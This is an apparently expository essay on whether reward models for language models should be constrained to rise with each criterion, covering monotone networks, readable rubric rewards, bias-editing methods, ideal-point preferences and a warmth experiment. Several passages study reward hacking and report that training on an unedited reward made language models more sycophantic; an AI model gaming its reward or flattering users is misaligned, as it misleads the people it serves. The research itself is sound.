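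The slope in criterion j is the sum over units i of aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × (the slope of σ at unit i). It can't be negative if the weights a and w are non-negative and σ never decreases. The weights v can have any sign, because they change only the input at which each unit's σ is evaluated.

In a deeper network built this way, the constraint applies to every path from a criterion to the reward. The embedding can first pass through any unrestricted network, as in one of Runje and Shankaranarayana's designs. Once its output joins the criterion scores, all later layers must be monotone, as in a deep lattice network. Criterion scores must not feed into the unrestricted network, because that would create a path without the constraint. Processing the embedding separately also avoids a convexity restriction. If the embedding directly enters a ReLU network with non-negative later weights, as in the formula above,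 the reward must be convex in the embedding as well as in the criterion scores.

*Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026) applies the same principle to the failure of material interfaces. Its network has one stream with exponentiated weights for the constrained input and two others for the input that can either raise or lower the output.

These guarantees concern inputs with known meanings. Requiring a network to be monotone in features it has learned is a much weaker constraint. *MonoNet* (2019) points out that the last layer of a standard network is already monotone in the features it receives, so requiring monotonicity there doesn't restrict what the whole network can do with its raw inputs. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) enforces monotonicity in selected parts of language models and reports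 that they become more robust, which is a different goal from ensuring that a more accurate answer never receives a lower reward.

The guarantee also depends on which text the embedding represents. If it represents the response, making an answer more accurate also changes the embedding, which can lower the reward. The guarantee then covers only responses with identical embeddings. If it represents only the prompt, all responses to that prompt share it, so a dominated response cannot get a higher reward than the one that dominates it.

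The prompt can even determine the weights. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) defines a hypernetwork as a network that takes one input and produces the weights of another network. Wehenkel and Louppe describe an earlier model of probability distributions in which a hypernetwork with strictly positive outputs supplies the weights of a monotone network. In a reward function, an unrestricted network could read the prompt p and produce a number uⱼ(p) for each weight, which would then be set to e^uⱼ(p). For a question about poisons, outputs of 1 for safety and −1 for thoroughness would give weights of about 2.7 and 0.4. For an algebra problem, the outputs could be reversed. The weights are fixed and positive for each prompt, so the earlier argument applies. ArmoRM's gating network is a simple case of this.

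Biases need no sign constraint, so the prompt can set them freely and thereby decide where a criterion stops earning credit. If c(p) is a number computed from the prompt, then

c(p) − ReLU(c(p) − s)

equals s up to c(p) and stays flat after that. With s as the thoroughness score, c(p) might be 2 for a request for synonyms and 5 for a request for a tutorial.

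## The case for fitting freely and inspecting the result

Sign constraints, lattices and monotonic networks all prevent a reward from falling when a criterion improves. Developers whose reward is a readable weighted sum can instead fit the weights freely and investigate any that have an unexpected sign. The argument for doing so is that a negative weight on a desirable criterion is evidence that something has gone wrong, and a constraint would hide that evidence by setting the weight to zero.

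### What a negative weight can reveal

If chance is an unlikely explanation, a negative weight usually has one of four causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping criteria | "Easy to read" and "easy to understand" get opposite signs | Drop one and refit | Merge them |
| Badly defined criterion | The score for detail keeps rising when an answer has too much of it | Plot preferences against the score | Reword or split the criterion |
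| Faulty judge | The judge reads a scale backward | Compare its scores with a person's | Change the prompt or the judge |
| Biased labels | Annotators favor confident answers over candid ones | Read the pairs in which the more candid answer lost | Collect new labels or override the weight |

In all four cases the constrained fit will usually give a weight of zero, roughly what an irrelevant criterion gets. The constraint does the most harm when the judge reads a scale backward. Suppose a criterion should have a weight of 0.3, but the judge gives its lowest scores to the best responses. The free fit gives −0.3, which ranks the responses correctly and lets the developer see the fault, while the constrained fit gives zero and discards a useful criterion.

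The constrained fit still shows evidence of the problem in gⱼ, which measures whether raising a weight would improve the fit. This value is clearly negative for a criterion that the constraint holds at zero and close to zero for an irrelevant one. But a developer who looks only at the weights can't tell the two criteria apart.

Gaebler and colleagues fitted a reward without sign constraints, inspected it, and corrected the positive weight they found on sycophancy. In another experiment, they altered a growing share of preference labels to favor job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. Language models trained with conventional neural rewards picked up the bias, while those trained with rewards based on a readable rubric changed little, whether or not the signs were constrained. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so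 the reward had little way to learn the stereotype.

### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built an early reward of this readable kind. They had a language model score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 criteria, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. They added the response's length as a fourteenth feature and rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they fitted a logistic regression to the differences in these features between the two responses in each pair, which is the Bradley–Terry fit with no constraint on the signs of the weights. They penalized large weights to limit overfitting.

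They took 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP contains replies that people wrote to Reddit posts. One version of the reward used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge, and another used Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter Google model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL into a standard reward model that outputs a single number. These models are now old, so the differences between the designs are more informative than the absolute results.

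| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features, GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.810 | 0.672 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 features, Flan-T5 as judge | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard, from Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

To measure the win rates, Go and colleagues drew 16 responses from a smaller model and kept the one with the highest reward. Claude 2 then compared it with a response picked at random from the same 16. When both designs used Flan-T5, the readable reward had a clearly higher win rate on HH-RLHF, where the standard errors are about 0.03. On SHP the difference is well within the error.

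The rank correlations come from a test of reward hacking. An existing reward model, trained on more data, served as the "gold" standard and labeled the comparisons. Go and colleagues fitted each design to those labels, ran best-of-n with increasing n, and checked whether the gold reward rose along with the fitted one. A correlation of 1 means the two always rose together. The standard model's correlation of 0.057 on SHP means the gold reward showed almost no consistent trend as the fitted reward rose. The results for GPT-3.5 come from an easier test, because n reached only 16 instead of 256.

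The readable rewards were also more stable. Two of them, fitted to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, gave similar rewards to the responses that best-of-n selected, while the rewards from two standard models diverged. A model with only fourteen weights can fit little noise, even when the signs of the weights are unconstrained.

It is less clear how much the 14 separate features contributed. Go and colleagues already got a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF using only the Flan-T5 judge's helpfulness score. The win rate was 0.715 with three features, 0.754 with six, 0.735 with ten and 0.742 with all 14. The standard errors range from 0.024 to 0.038, so these results overlap and give no good reason to prefer six features to 14. Most of the improvement over the standard model seems to come from asking a language model to judge the response at all.

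### Reading the weights

The free fits on HH-RLHF gave several desirable criteria negative weights.

| Criterion | Weight with GPT-3.5 as judge | Weight with Flan-T5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Understanding the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considering individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

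Every judged scale runs from bad to good, even when the criterion's name is negative. The scale for "biased" runs from very biased at 1 to not biased at all at 10. Every negative weight in the table therefore violates monotonicity. With Flan-T5 as the judge, making a response one standard deviation more readable lowers its chance of beating an otherwise equal response from 50% to 47%.

With 10,000 or more comparisons, the standard error of each weight should be roughly 0.03 or less, unless the criteria overlap very heavily. Chance could easily explain the −0.008 on intent but is unlikely to explain the −0.120 on readability.

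Changing the judge reverses the signs on readability and relevance even though the human choices are the same, so annotators disliking readable answers is not enough to explain the result. The Flan-T5 judge's scores may be poor, or they may overlap in a way that GPT-3.5's do not.

Overlap between features is a plausible explanation for negative weights. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between the features, and correlated features can get negative weights even when each one goes with better ratings. For readability, the judge assesses whether the response "is easy to read and not too technical", which is very close to assessing whether it is easy to understand. With Flan-T5, the weights on these two features nearly cancel, so a response that is one standard deviation better on both gains only 0.004. A developer could test this explanation by dropping one of the two features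 and refitting.

The criterion for considering individual preferences has a negative weight with both judges, so replacing the judge would not solve the problem. The definition may be at fault, because the judge must decide whether the reply "fails to consider" the user's preferences but give the highest score to replies that do consider them. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since other criteria with the same reversed wording got positive weights. The conversations are also single-turn, and the judge often has no information about the user's preferences, so the score may mostly reflect something else.

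A constrained fit would probably have given these criteria weights of zero, and nobody would have had a reason to ask about them.

### Features without a stated direction

A sign constraint requires someone to decide beforehand whether more of a feature is good or bad. Some later methods find the features first, so there is nothing to constrain until after a free fit.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of features for Go and colleagues' design. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 preferred responses with five others and proposed five features that set it apart. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept the features whose descriptions best helped a second language model predict the text of the responses. They then scored responses on these features and fitted the weights as before.

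| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by Go and colleagues | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

Some of the fitted signs are unsurprising, such as the negative weight (−0.172) for "provides minimal detail and context" on SHP. Others reveal something about the people who made the choices. On the same dataset, "includes an admission of incomplete knowledge" has a weight of −0.115 and "uses a definitive negative tone" has a weight of 0.122. A developer who wants candid answers would want to know this before training on the data. A sign constraint could not have revealed or corrected the problem if the rubric had no criterion for candor.

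*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) also assigns directions afterward. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o describes each feature, and the researchers label it positive or negative by its correlation with human preferences. The sign of that correlation can differ from the sign of the feature's weight, as with the thoroughness criterion that correlated with better ratings but had a negative weight.

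Developers can also inspect the judgments before fitting a reward to them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures which traits go with winning responses in different datasets. In data from general "arenas", where members of the public vote between chatbots' answers, less harmful responses had almost no advantage. A reward fitted to those votes could easily give harmlessness too little weight, and requiring a non-negative weight would not fix that.

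### Weights that change with the prompt

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, keep the readable scores but let the weights vary with the prompt, as ArmoRM does. Their reward depends on the response only through its scores on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety. A separate network computes each concept's weight from the prompt. Unlike ArmoRM's gating weights, which are always positive, these can have either sign, so verbosity can lower the reward for one prompt and raise it for another.

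Scoring every response on ten concepts is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues collected labels in batches of 320, choosing those expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. This improved the model's accuracy on the concepts faster than random labeling did, but its accuracy in predicting the preferred response was about the same with every labeling method. They computed the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a reward would predict people's choices.

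They also warn about information leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. If the "safety" score also reflects politeness, for example, the sign of its weight no longer shows whether safety raises or lowers the reward.

### Testing reward models that have no readable weights

Most reward models read raw text and have no weight for accuracy or candor. A simple test compares the average rewards of responses with and without some attribute, but other differences between the two groups can distort the result. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, although the first letter should not affect the reward.

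One such review got a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made it start with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites, as the RATE method does, gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole dataset, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the number of typos increased, while the simpler estimates became less accurate.

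For real reward models too, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. RATE suggests that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the new model may have started to penalize complexity. Correcting one attribute may have pushed another in the wrong direction, which the developers could discover only by checking attributes they had not set out to change.

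The method is fairly cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 short reviews, but someone still has to judge whether the rewrites changed the intended attribute. Reber and colleagues point out that the effects don't directly predict how a language model will behave after training on the reward.

*reward-lens* (2026) finds a direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, moves the activity along that direction and records the change in reward. In the reward model Skywork, moving one unit toward agreement raised the reward by about 1.0, and moving toward hedging raised it by 0.71. A developer worried about sycophancy would want to investigate the agreement result. In another reward model, ArmoRM, the reward did not align closely with any of the six concepts tested.

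### Correcting the reward after inspection

Once developers have found an unwanted effect, they may be able to remove it without retraining the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal features. They first train an encoder to recognize attributes such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, using rewritten responses to establish which direction means more of each. For each attribute they then find the direction c in which the internal features vary with it, and change the last layer's weights w to

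w′ = w − λ × (w·c / c·c) × c.

If w = (3, 1) and c = (1, 1), then w·c = 4 and c·c = 2. With λ = 1, the new weights are (1, −1), and moving the features along c no longer changes the reward. With λ = 0.5, the new weights are (2, 0), and moving the features along c changes the reward half as much as before. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a fixed limit.

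The method then selects up to four edits for each new dataset, based on how strongly the rewards vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the rewards. It needs the responses and their rewards, but no new human judgments. Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks of misleading style. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, only brought average accuracy on that benchmark to about the level of random guessing.

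The method worked better when it chose a single edit for each dataset, gaining 15.7 points on the hardest benchmark and 6.0 on another, compared with 10.1 and 1.0 when it used one fixed edit everywhere. A sign constraint could not handle several of the attributes well. For example, developers have no general reason to want longer or shorter answers.

### The reply from the constraint's defenders

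Inspection protects a reward only if someone does it. Go and colleagues published all 14 weights for each judge on HH-RLHF, but they mainly discuss the largest positive ones, and the negative ones appear in an appendix. Their importance ranking orders almost all the features from highest weight to lowest, which puts readability last, even though its negative weight was the sixth largest of the 14 in absolute value.

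Inspection also takes more work as the reward function gains weights. Gaebler and colleagues fitted 89 weights for each of three language models, which makes 267 signs to check, and every refit can change them. If the weights depend on the prompt, nobody can check them all. BiasReducer automates part of the search, but only for attributes named in advance. Gaebler and colleagues note that methods for discovering biases often stop at finding them. They suggest sign constraints, which apply at every refit even if nobody inspects the result, as a more general form of prevention.

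Wrong weights that look harmless can also matter once a language model trains on the reward. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with a reward model before and after editing it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 evaluate the language models' responses.

| Language model | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
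| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Training on the original reward made both models more verbose and more sycophantic, even as their rated quality rose. The increases in sycophancy were small but consistent across both models. Training on the edited reward avoided them without lowering quality, which also supports inspecting the reward, but only if this is done before training.

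A simple model shows how a small weight can have a large effect. Suppose the original language model's scores on the criteria are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training subtracts a penalty of strength β for drifting away from that model. In the ideal case, training changes the average score on criterion j by

(wⱼ + Σₖ ρⱼₖwₖ) / β,

where the sum covers the other criteria and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between criteria j and k. A weaker penalty means a smaller β and a larger change.

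With Flan-T5 as the judge, the weight on readability is −0.120 and the other 13 weights add up to 1.433. If readability were uncorrelated with the other features and β were 0.25, training would lower average readability by 0.48 standard deviations. If readability instead had a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other features, training would raise the average by 1.24 standard deviations, because responses that are better in other ways would also tend to be more readable. Average readability falls only if the correlation is below about 0.08.

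Go and colleagues' best-of-n results are closer to the second case. Readability increased with n, but less than detail and attention to context did. But best-of-n can only select from responses the original model already writes. Reinforcement learning can find responses that are more detailed but no more readable. As the correlation between detail and readability weakens, the negative weight has more influence on what the model learns.

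## The case that good rewards are not monotone

Some responses get worse as their score on a stated criterion rises, so a negative weight on that criterion isn't always the mistake that the earlier arguments take it to be. People may want some detail but not too much, or value helpfulness only when the answer is safe. A reward that matches such preferences has to decrease over part of a criterion's range, and a monotonicity constraint would rule it out.

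### Three ways a preference can turn

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal point | With all else fixed, the reward rises with a criterion up to some level and falls beyond it | Advice on a mild headache is better with one warning than with none, but worse with twelve |
| Interaction | The score on another criterion determines whether more of this one raises or lowers the reward | Clearer steps improve a harmless recipe but make instructions for a poison worse |
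| Dependence on context or person | The prompt or the user determines whether more of a criterion raises or lowers the reward | More detail improves a tutorial but spoils the answer to a yes-or-no question |

Many interactions are compatible with monotonicity, including the one between clarity and accuracy in the earlier lattice. Weights that vary with the prompt are also compatible with it, as long as they stay positive.

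If a feature's weight changes sign between prompts, the reward still moves in one direction as the feature increases among the responses to any one prompt. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so a developer could handle this case by choosing the sign for each kind of request. Ideal points and sign-changing interactions are harder to handle because they reverse the direction among responses to the same prompt.

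### Ideal points and single peaks

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that people judge options by their distance from an ideal. Suppose five answers have detail scores of 1 to 5. A user whose ideal is 2.2 ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, and a user whose ideal is 3.9 ranks them 4, 3, 5, 2, 1. Folding the line of scores at a user's ideal and reading outward from the fold gives that user's ranking. Coombs's method, called unfolding, infers the shared line and each person's place on it from many people's rankings.

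In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied a looser condition, single-peaked preferences, which fall as one moves away from the peak in either direction, possibly faster on one side. Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median voter's favorite beats every other option in a majority vote. If three such annotators prefer detail levels of 1, 2 and 5, a majority prefers 2 to any other level. A reward that follows the majority therefore peaks at 2, although one of the three wants much more detail.

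These theories allow different numbers of rankings. Five answers can be ranked in 120 ways. If more detail is always better, only one ranking is possible. Single-peakedness allows 16, because the least liked answer in any group must be either the least or the most detailed. Coombs's model allows at most 11 for any given set of positions, because it also requires people to like two answers equally if they are equally far from their ideal, on either side.

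An ideal point is easy to fit. Let d be the detail score and a the ideal, and let the reward be the negative squared distance:

−(d − a)² = 2ad − d² − a².

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels out, leaving an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with two features, d and d². If the fitted weights are 1.2 on d and −0.2 on d², the reward peaks at d = 1.2/(2 × 0.2) = 3. Requiring both weights to be non-negative would exclude this reward.

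The same fit can test whether a preference reverses as detail increases. A reversal requires both a negative weight on d² and a peak inside the range of the data, because a negative weight alone may only mean diminishing returns. For example, a user whose ideal is 7 on a scale that ends at 5 always prefers more detail, so a monotone preference is one whose ideal lies outside the scale. For the same reason, comparisons among responses that all fall short of the ideal cannot show that it exists.

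Coombs and George Avrunin later explained why single peaks should be common. As the amount of something increases, its benefits tend to level off, while its drawbacks tend to grow faster and faster. Suppose successive points of detail add 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 to an answer's value through useful information, but subtract 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 through reading effort. The net changes are 2.5, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, so the best answer has two points of detail.

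This explanation also gives defenders of the constraint their best reply. If information and reading effort are separate inputs, the reward can always rise with information and fall with reading effort. It peaks only when the input is detail, because adding detail increases both. Whether a preference is monotone therefore depends partly on how developers word the criteria, and they can sometimes remove the peak by rewording them.

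### Where the assumption that more is better comes from

Economists usually assume that consumers prefer more of a good to less. They justify this by arguing that people can throw away or ignore whatever they don't want, and that prices, rather than satiation, stop them from buying more. Readers can't ignore excess detail in an answer as easily, because they have to go through the unwanted paragraphs to find the useful ones.

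Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains systems to pursive several goals at once, usually assumes that utility rises with each goal, however it combines them. This lets an algorithm discard every policy that another policy dominates, before anyone has decided how to trade the goals off. But if utility starts to fall once a goal passes some level, the algorithm may discard the best policy. For instance, it would drop a moderately warm assistant in favor of an extremely warm one that is otherwise the same, even if moderate warmth is better.

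Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for many goals. Shi and Knox, whose method starts from non-negative weights by default, give the example of route planning, where a faster trip is better if cost, safety and comfort are the same.

Monotonicity is less reasonable for some properties of text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal reward as a set of scores with non-negative weights for qualities such as factual accuracy, politeness and response length. The weights depend on the prompt and the two responses, so length can have zero weight where it is irrelevant. But it can never count against a response, even one that is far too long.

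### Ideal points in preference learning

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, brought Coombs's model into preference learning for language models. Their main aim was to represent disagreement between users, which ordinary reward models treat as noise. A network f turns each prompt and response into a point in a learned space, and each user i has an ideal point aᵢ. With x and y as two responses to the same prompt,

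P(x preferred to y) = h(‖f(y) − f(aᵢ)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²),

where h is an increasing function that equals one-half at zero. If h is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with negative squared distance as the reward.

Learning a separate ideal point for every user would take too much data, so PAL learns a few prototypes and sets each user's ideal point to a weighted average of them. If the prototypes are at 1 and 5 on a line, a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal point of 4. A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights, because the network and the prototypes stay fixed.

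A second version of PAL makes the ideal depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. It is still an ideal-point model because every response vector f has length 1. Its squared distance from a user's vector z is therefore 1 + ‖z‖² − 2(f·z), so the response with the largest inner product is also the nearest.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether real preferences reverse direction. Letting users have different ideals barely changed PAL's accuracy on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The researchers suspect that the strict instructions given to annotators had removed most of the disagreement.

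Gains were larger when the data had built-in disagreement. The final version, *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used a variant of the Reddit data in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes, the best model was 92.8% accurate for users in the training data and 91.6% for new users after ten comparisons each. A standard method that ignores differences between users got 58.9% and 55.4%. This clearly shows that a model can learn which users prefer longer summaries and which prefer shorter ones. But each simulated user's preference is monotone in length, so none of them has an ideal length.

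High accuracy on real data would not show whether good rewards are monotone either. PAL's ideal points lie in a learned space, and the distance to such a point can fall steadily as an answer gets more detailed. An ordinary reward model that takes raw text as input can also give rewards that rise and then fall with detail, since nothing constrains them to be monotone. A direct test would score answers on the criterion itself and compare a monotone curve with one that can change direction.

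Later work keeps the personalization but moves away from literal ideal points. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) scores a response by the inner product of its learned features and a vector for each user. It likens the user's vector to an ideal point but grants that an inner product isn't strictly a distance. With an inner product, moving further in the user's preferred direction always raises the reward unless the feature vectors have a fixed length, so any peak has to come from the features. The paper also points out that PAL can't represent users whose ideals lie outside the range of its prototypes, such as a user with an ideal of 6 in the example above.

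### STAIR and helpfulness that lowers the reward

The clearest deliberate use of a non-monotone reward is in *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to reason about the safety risks of a request before answering. The model explores many chains of reasoning and rates its own final answers for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, each on a scale from −1 to 1. S is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones.

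The researchers wanted a reward R(H, S) with three properties:

- Every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one.
- More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one.
- At some fixed level of safety, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness, and at some fixed level of helpfulness, they equal differences in safety.

The reason for the second property is that an unsafe answer is "helpful" when it gives good instructions for doing harm. For example, a precise bomb recipe is more dangerous than a vague one.

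To find such a reward, they assume that its slope in helpfulness depends only on safety. If F(S) is that slope, then R = F(S)·H + G(S) for some function G. Let C₁ be the fixed level of safety in the third property and C₂ the fixed level of helpfulness. At S = C₁, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness only if F(C₁) = 1. At H = C₂, they equal differences in safety only if C₂·F(S) + G(S) = S + c, where c is a constant. Solving for G gives

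R = F(S)·H + S − C₂·F(S) + c.

Only the first term contains H, so ∂R/∂H = F(S). The second property therefore requires F(S) to be positive when S is positive and negative when S is negative. Because F is continuous, it must be zero at S = 0.

Zhang and colleagues use the simplest case, with F(S) = S, C₁ = 1, C₂ = −1 and c = 0. The formula becomes

R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2),

and the slope in helpfulness is simply S.

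| | H = −1 | H = 0 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer, S = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer, S = −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Since H + 2 is always at least 1, the reward has the same sign as S, so safe answers always score higher than unsafe ones. If C₂ were 1 instead, the formula would give R = S·H, and a completely unhelpful answer would get a reward of 1 if it were unsafe and −1 if it were safe.

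The slope in safety is H + 2, which lies between 1 and 3, so the reward is monotone in safety. It is not monotone in helpfulness, and it can be higher for an answer that is worse on both. An answer with S = −0.4 and H = 1 gets −1.2, while one with S = −0.5 and H = −1 gets −0.5. Whether that is right depends on what the safety score measures. If it measures only how dangerous the topic is, the more helpful answer may well do more harm. If it already reflects how much the answer would help someone cause harm, the formula counts the same danger twice.

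The slope is small when S is near zero, which limits the effect of errors in borderline cases. If the model rates a slightly safe answer at −0.1 instead of 0.1, each extra point of helpfulness lowers the reward by only 0.1.

A monotone reward could achieve part of the same goal. For example, 2S + max(0, S)·H ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one and never falls when either score rises. This reward ignores the helpfulness of unsafe answers instead of penalizing it. The difference matters mainly when all candidates are unsafe and have similar safety scores, as may happen early in training or under a well-disguised attack.

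STAIR raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety training from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1, and its win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary instructions from 25.6% to 38.7%. The main ablation studies varied the data mix, the use of comparisons between individual reasoning steps, and the number of training rounds, but not the shape of the reward, so it's unclear how much the negative slope contributed. STAIR's designers also chose the reward to express what they wanted, rather than estimating it from anyone's choices.

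### Warmth

The best experimental evidence that people's ratings can rise and then fall as a trait increases concerns warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, with about 400 people per version. The versions differed in how strongly the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in a "relationship-seeking" direction, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unchanged) to 1 (very warm and personal). Participants talked with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated how likeable and how engaging it was, giving more than 37,000 ratings in total.

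On average, people rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100. But ratings peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The fitted curve had a positive linear term and negative squared and cubed terms, all highly significant.

Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the fall can't be explained by generous raters choosing moderately warm ones. A loss of quality doesn't seem to explain it either. In a separate study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, while coherence showed no significant trend. Most benchmark scores also stayed within 2–5% of the unchanged model's.

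The experiment therefore shows a real reversal in how people respond to the dose, but not that they would like a response less if only its warmth increased. The dose also changed humor, displays of emotion and claims to have lived through human experiences, and in automated tests it made the model much more sycophantic. Suppose a reward equals warmth minus false claims about lived experience, each measured in points. If warmth is 1, 2 and 3 at successive doses and false claims are 0, 0 and 2, the reward is 1, 2 and 1. It peaks at the middle dose even though it is monotone in warmth.

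The curve is also an average over people who each saw only one version. If half of users would rate three increasing doses 50, 60 and 62, and the other half would rate them 50, 48 and 40, the averages would be 50, 54 and 51, which peak in the middle although no user's ratings do. This is a realistic concern because, judging by their answers before the trial, 56% of participants were enthusiastic about humanlike AI and 44% were sceptical. A developer who uses a single reward for everyone would still want it to peak, but one who personalizes the reward might not.

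The result also depended on when the researchers asked and what they asked about. In the first conversation, the warmer versions scored 11 points higher on engagement than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4. A reward trained on ratings from the first conversation would therefore overvalue warmth. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any time.

Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, which is below the peak. Comparisons between typical responses from such models would mostly show that warmer is better. A monotone reward would fit those comparisons well, but it would keep rising with warmth after training had pushed the model past 0.5.

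### Length, caution and hedging

Many people complain about answers that are too long, but there are few measurements of the length beyond which answers get worse. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, concludes that short messages can frustrate users, that long ones can lose their attention, and that the best length changes during a conversation. It also notes that few studies have examined length directly.

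*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) found a curve that rises and falls, in conversations with a bot built for Amazon's Alexa. Ratings rose with the average length of the user's messages up to about 12 characters and then fell. But the researchers suspected that their bot handled longer messages badly, so the curve may reflect the bot's limitations rather than a preference. Ratings also rose with the length of the bot's messages, but the researchers were cautious about this result too, because the parts of the system that wrote short replies tended to handle unpleasant situations, such as offensive users.

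More recent data show a strong preference for longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for other features and for the model that wrote them. Because the analysis fitted a single weight to the logarithm of the word count, it could represent diminishing returns but not a peak. The median response had only 57 words, so many responses may also have been too short to reveal one.

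The same data give better evidence that preferences depend on context and person. Length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, and for less with people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. On a standardized scale, the weight on length averaged 0.23 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights were normally distributed, about 9% of people would have a negative weight, and a reward that always rises with length would have the wrong sign for them.

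Those people are hard to identify. The data had a median of six conversations per person, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only about 0.02. The most useful personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%.

The weight on caution shows how a linear fit can hide a peak. Phrases that express caution had a weight of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.16. People may not care about such phrases, or they may like a moderate number of them. If typical responses lie on both sides of an ideal point, the rise and the fall cancel out and the fitted line is flat. Adding a squared term to the fit could distinguish these explanations.

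There is some experimental evidence that the benefits of hedging peak at a medium level. When 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from an AI, those who saw a medium level of uncertainty in its wording performed better and reported more trust and satisfaction than those who saw a high or low level. With only three levels, however, the result could come from the particular phrases used. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people's reactions to an AI's expressions of uncertainty are highly sensitive to phrasing.

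Even if satisfaction really did peak, that would not prove that the reward should. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) explains that researchers have urged developers to make language models express uncertainty so that people don't rely on them too much. When an answer is very uncertain, explaining the uncertainty in full may annoy users but still be what the developer wants.

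## Accuracy and readability with and without the constraint

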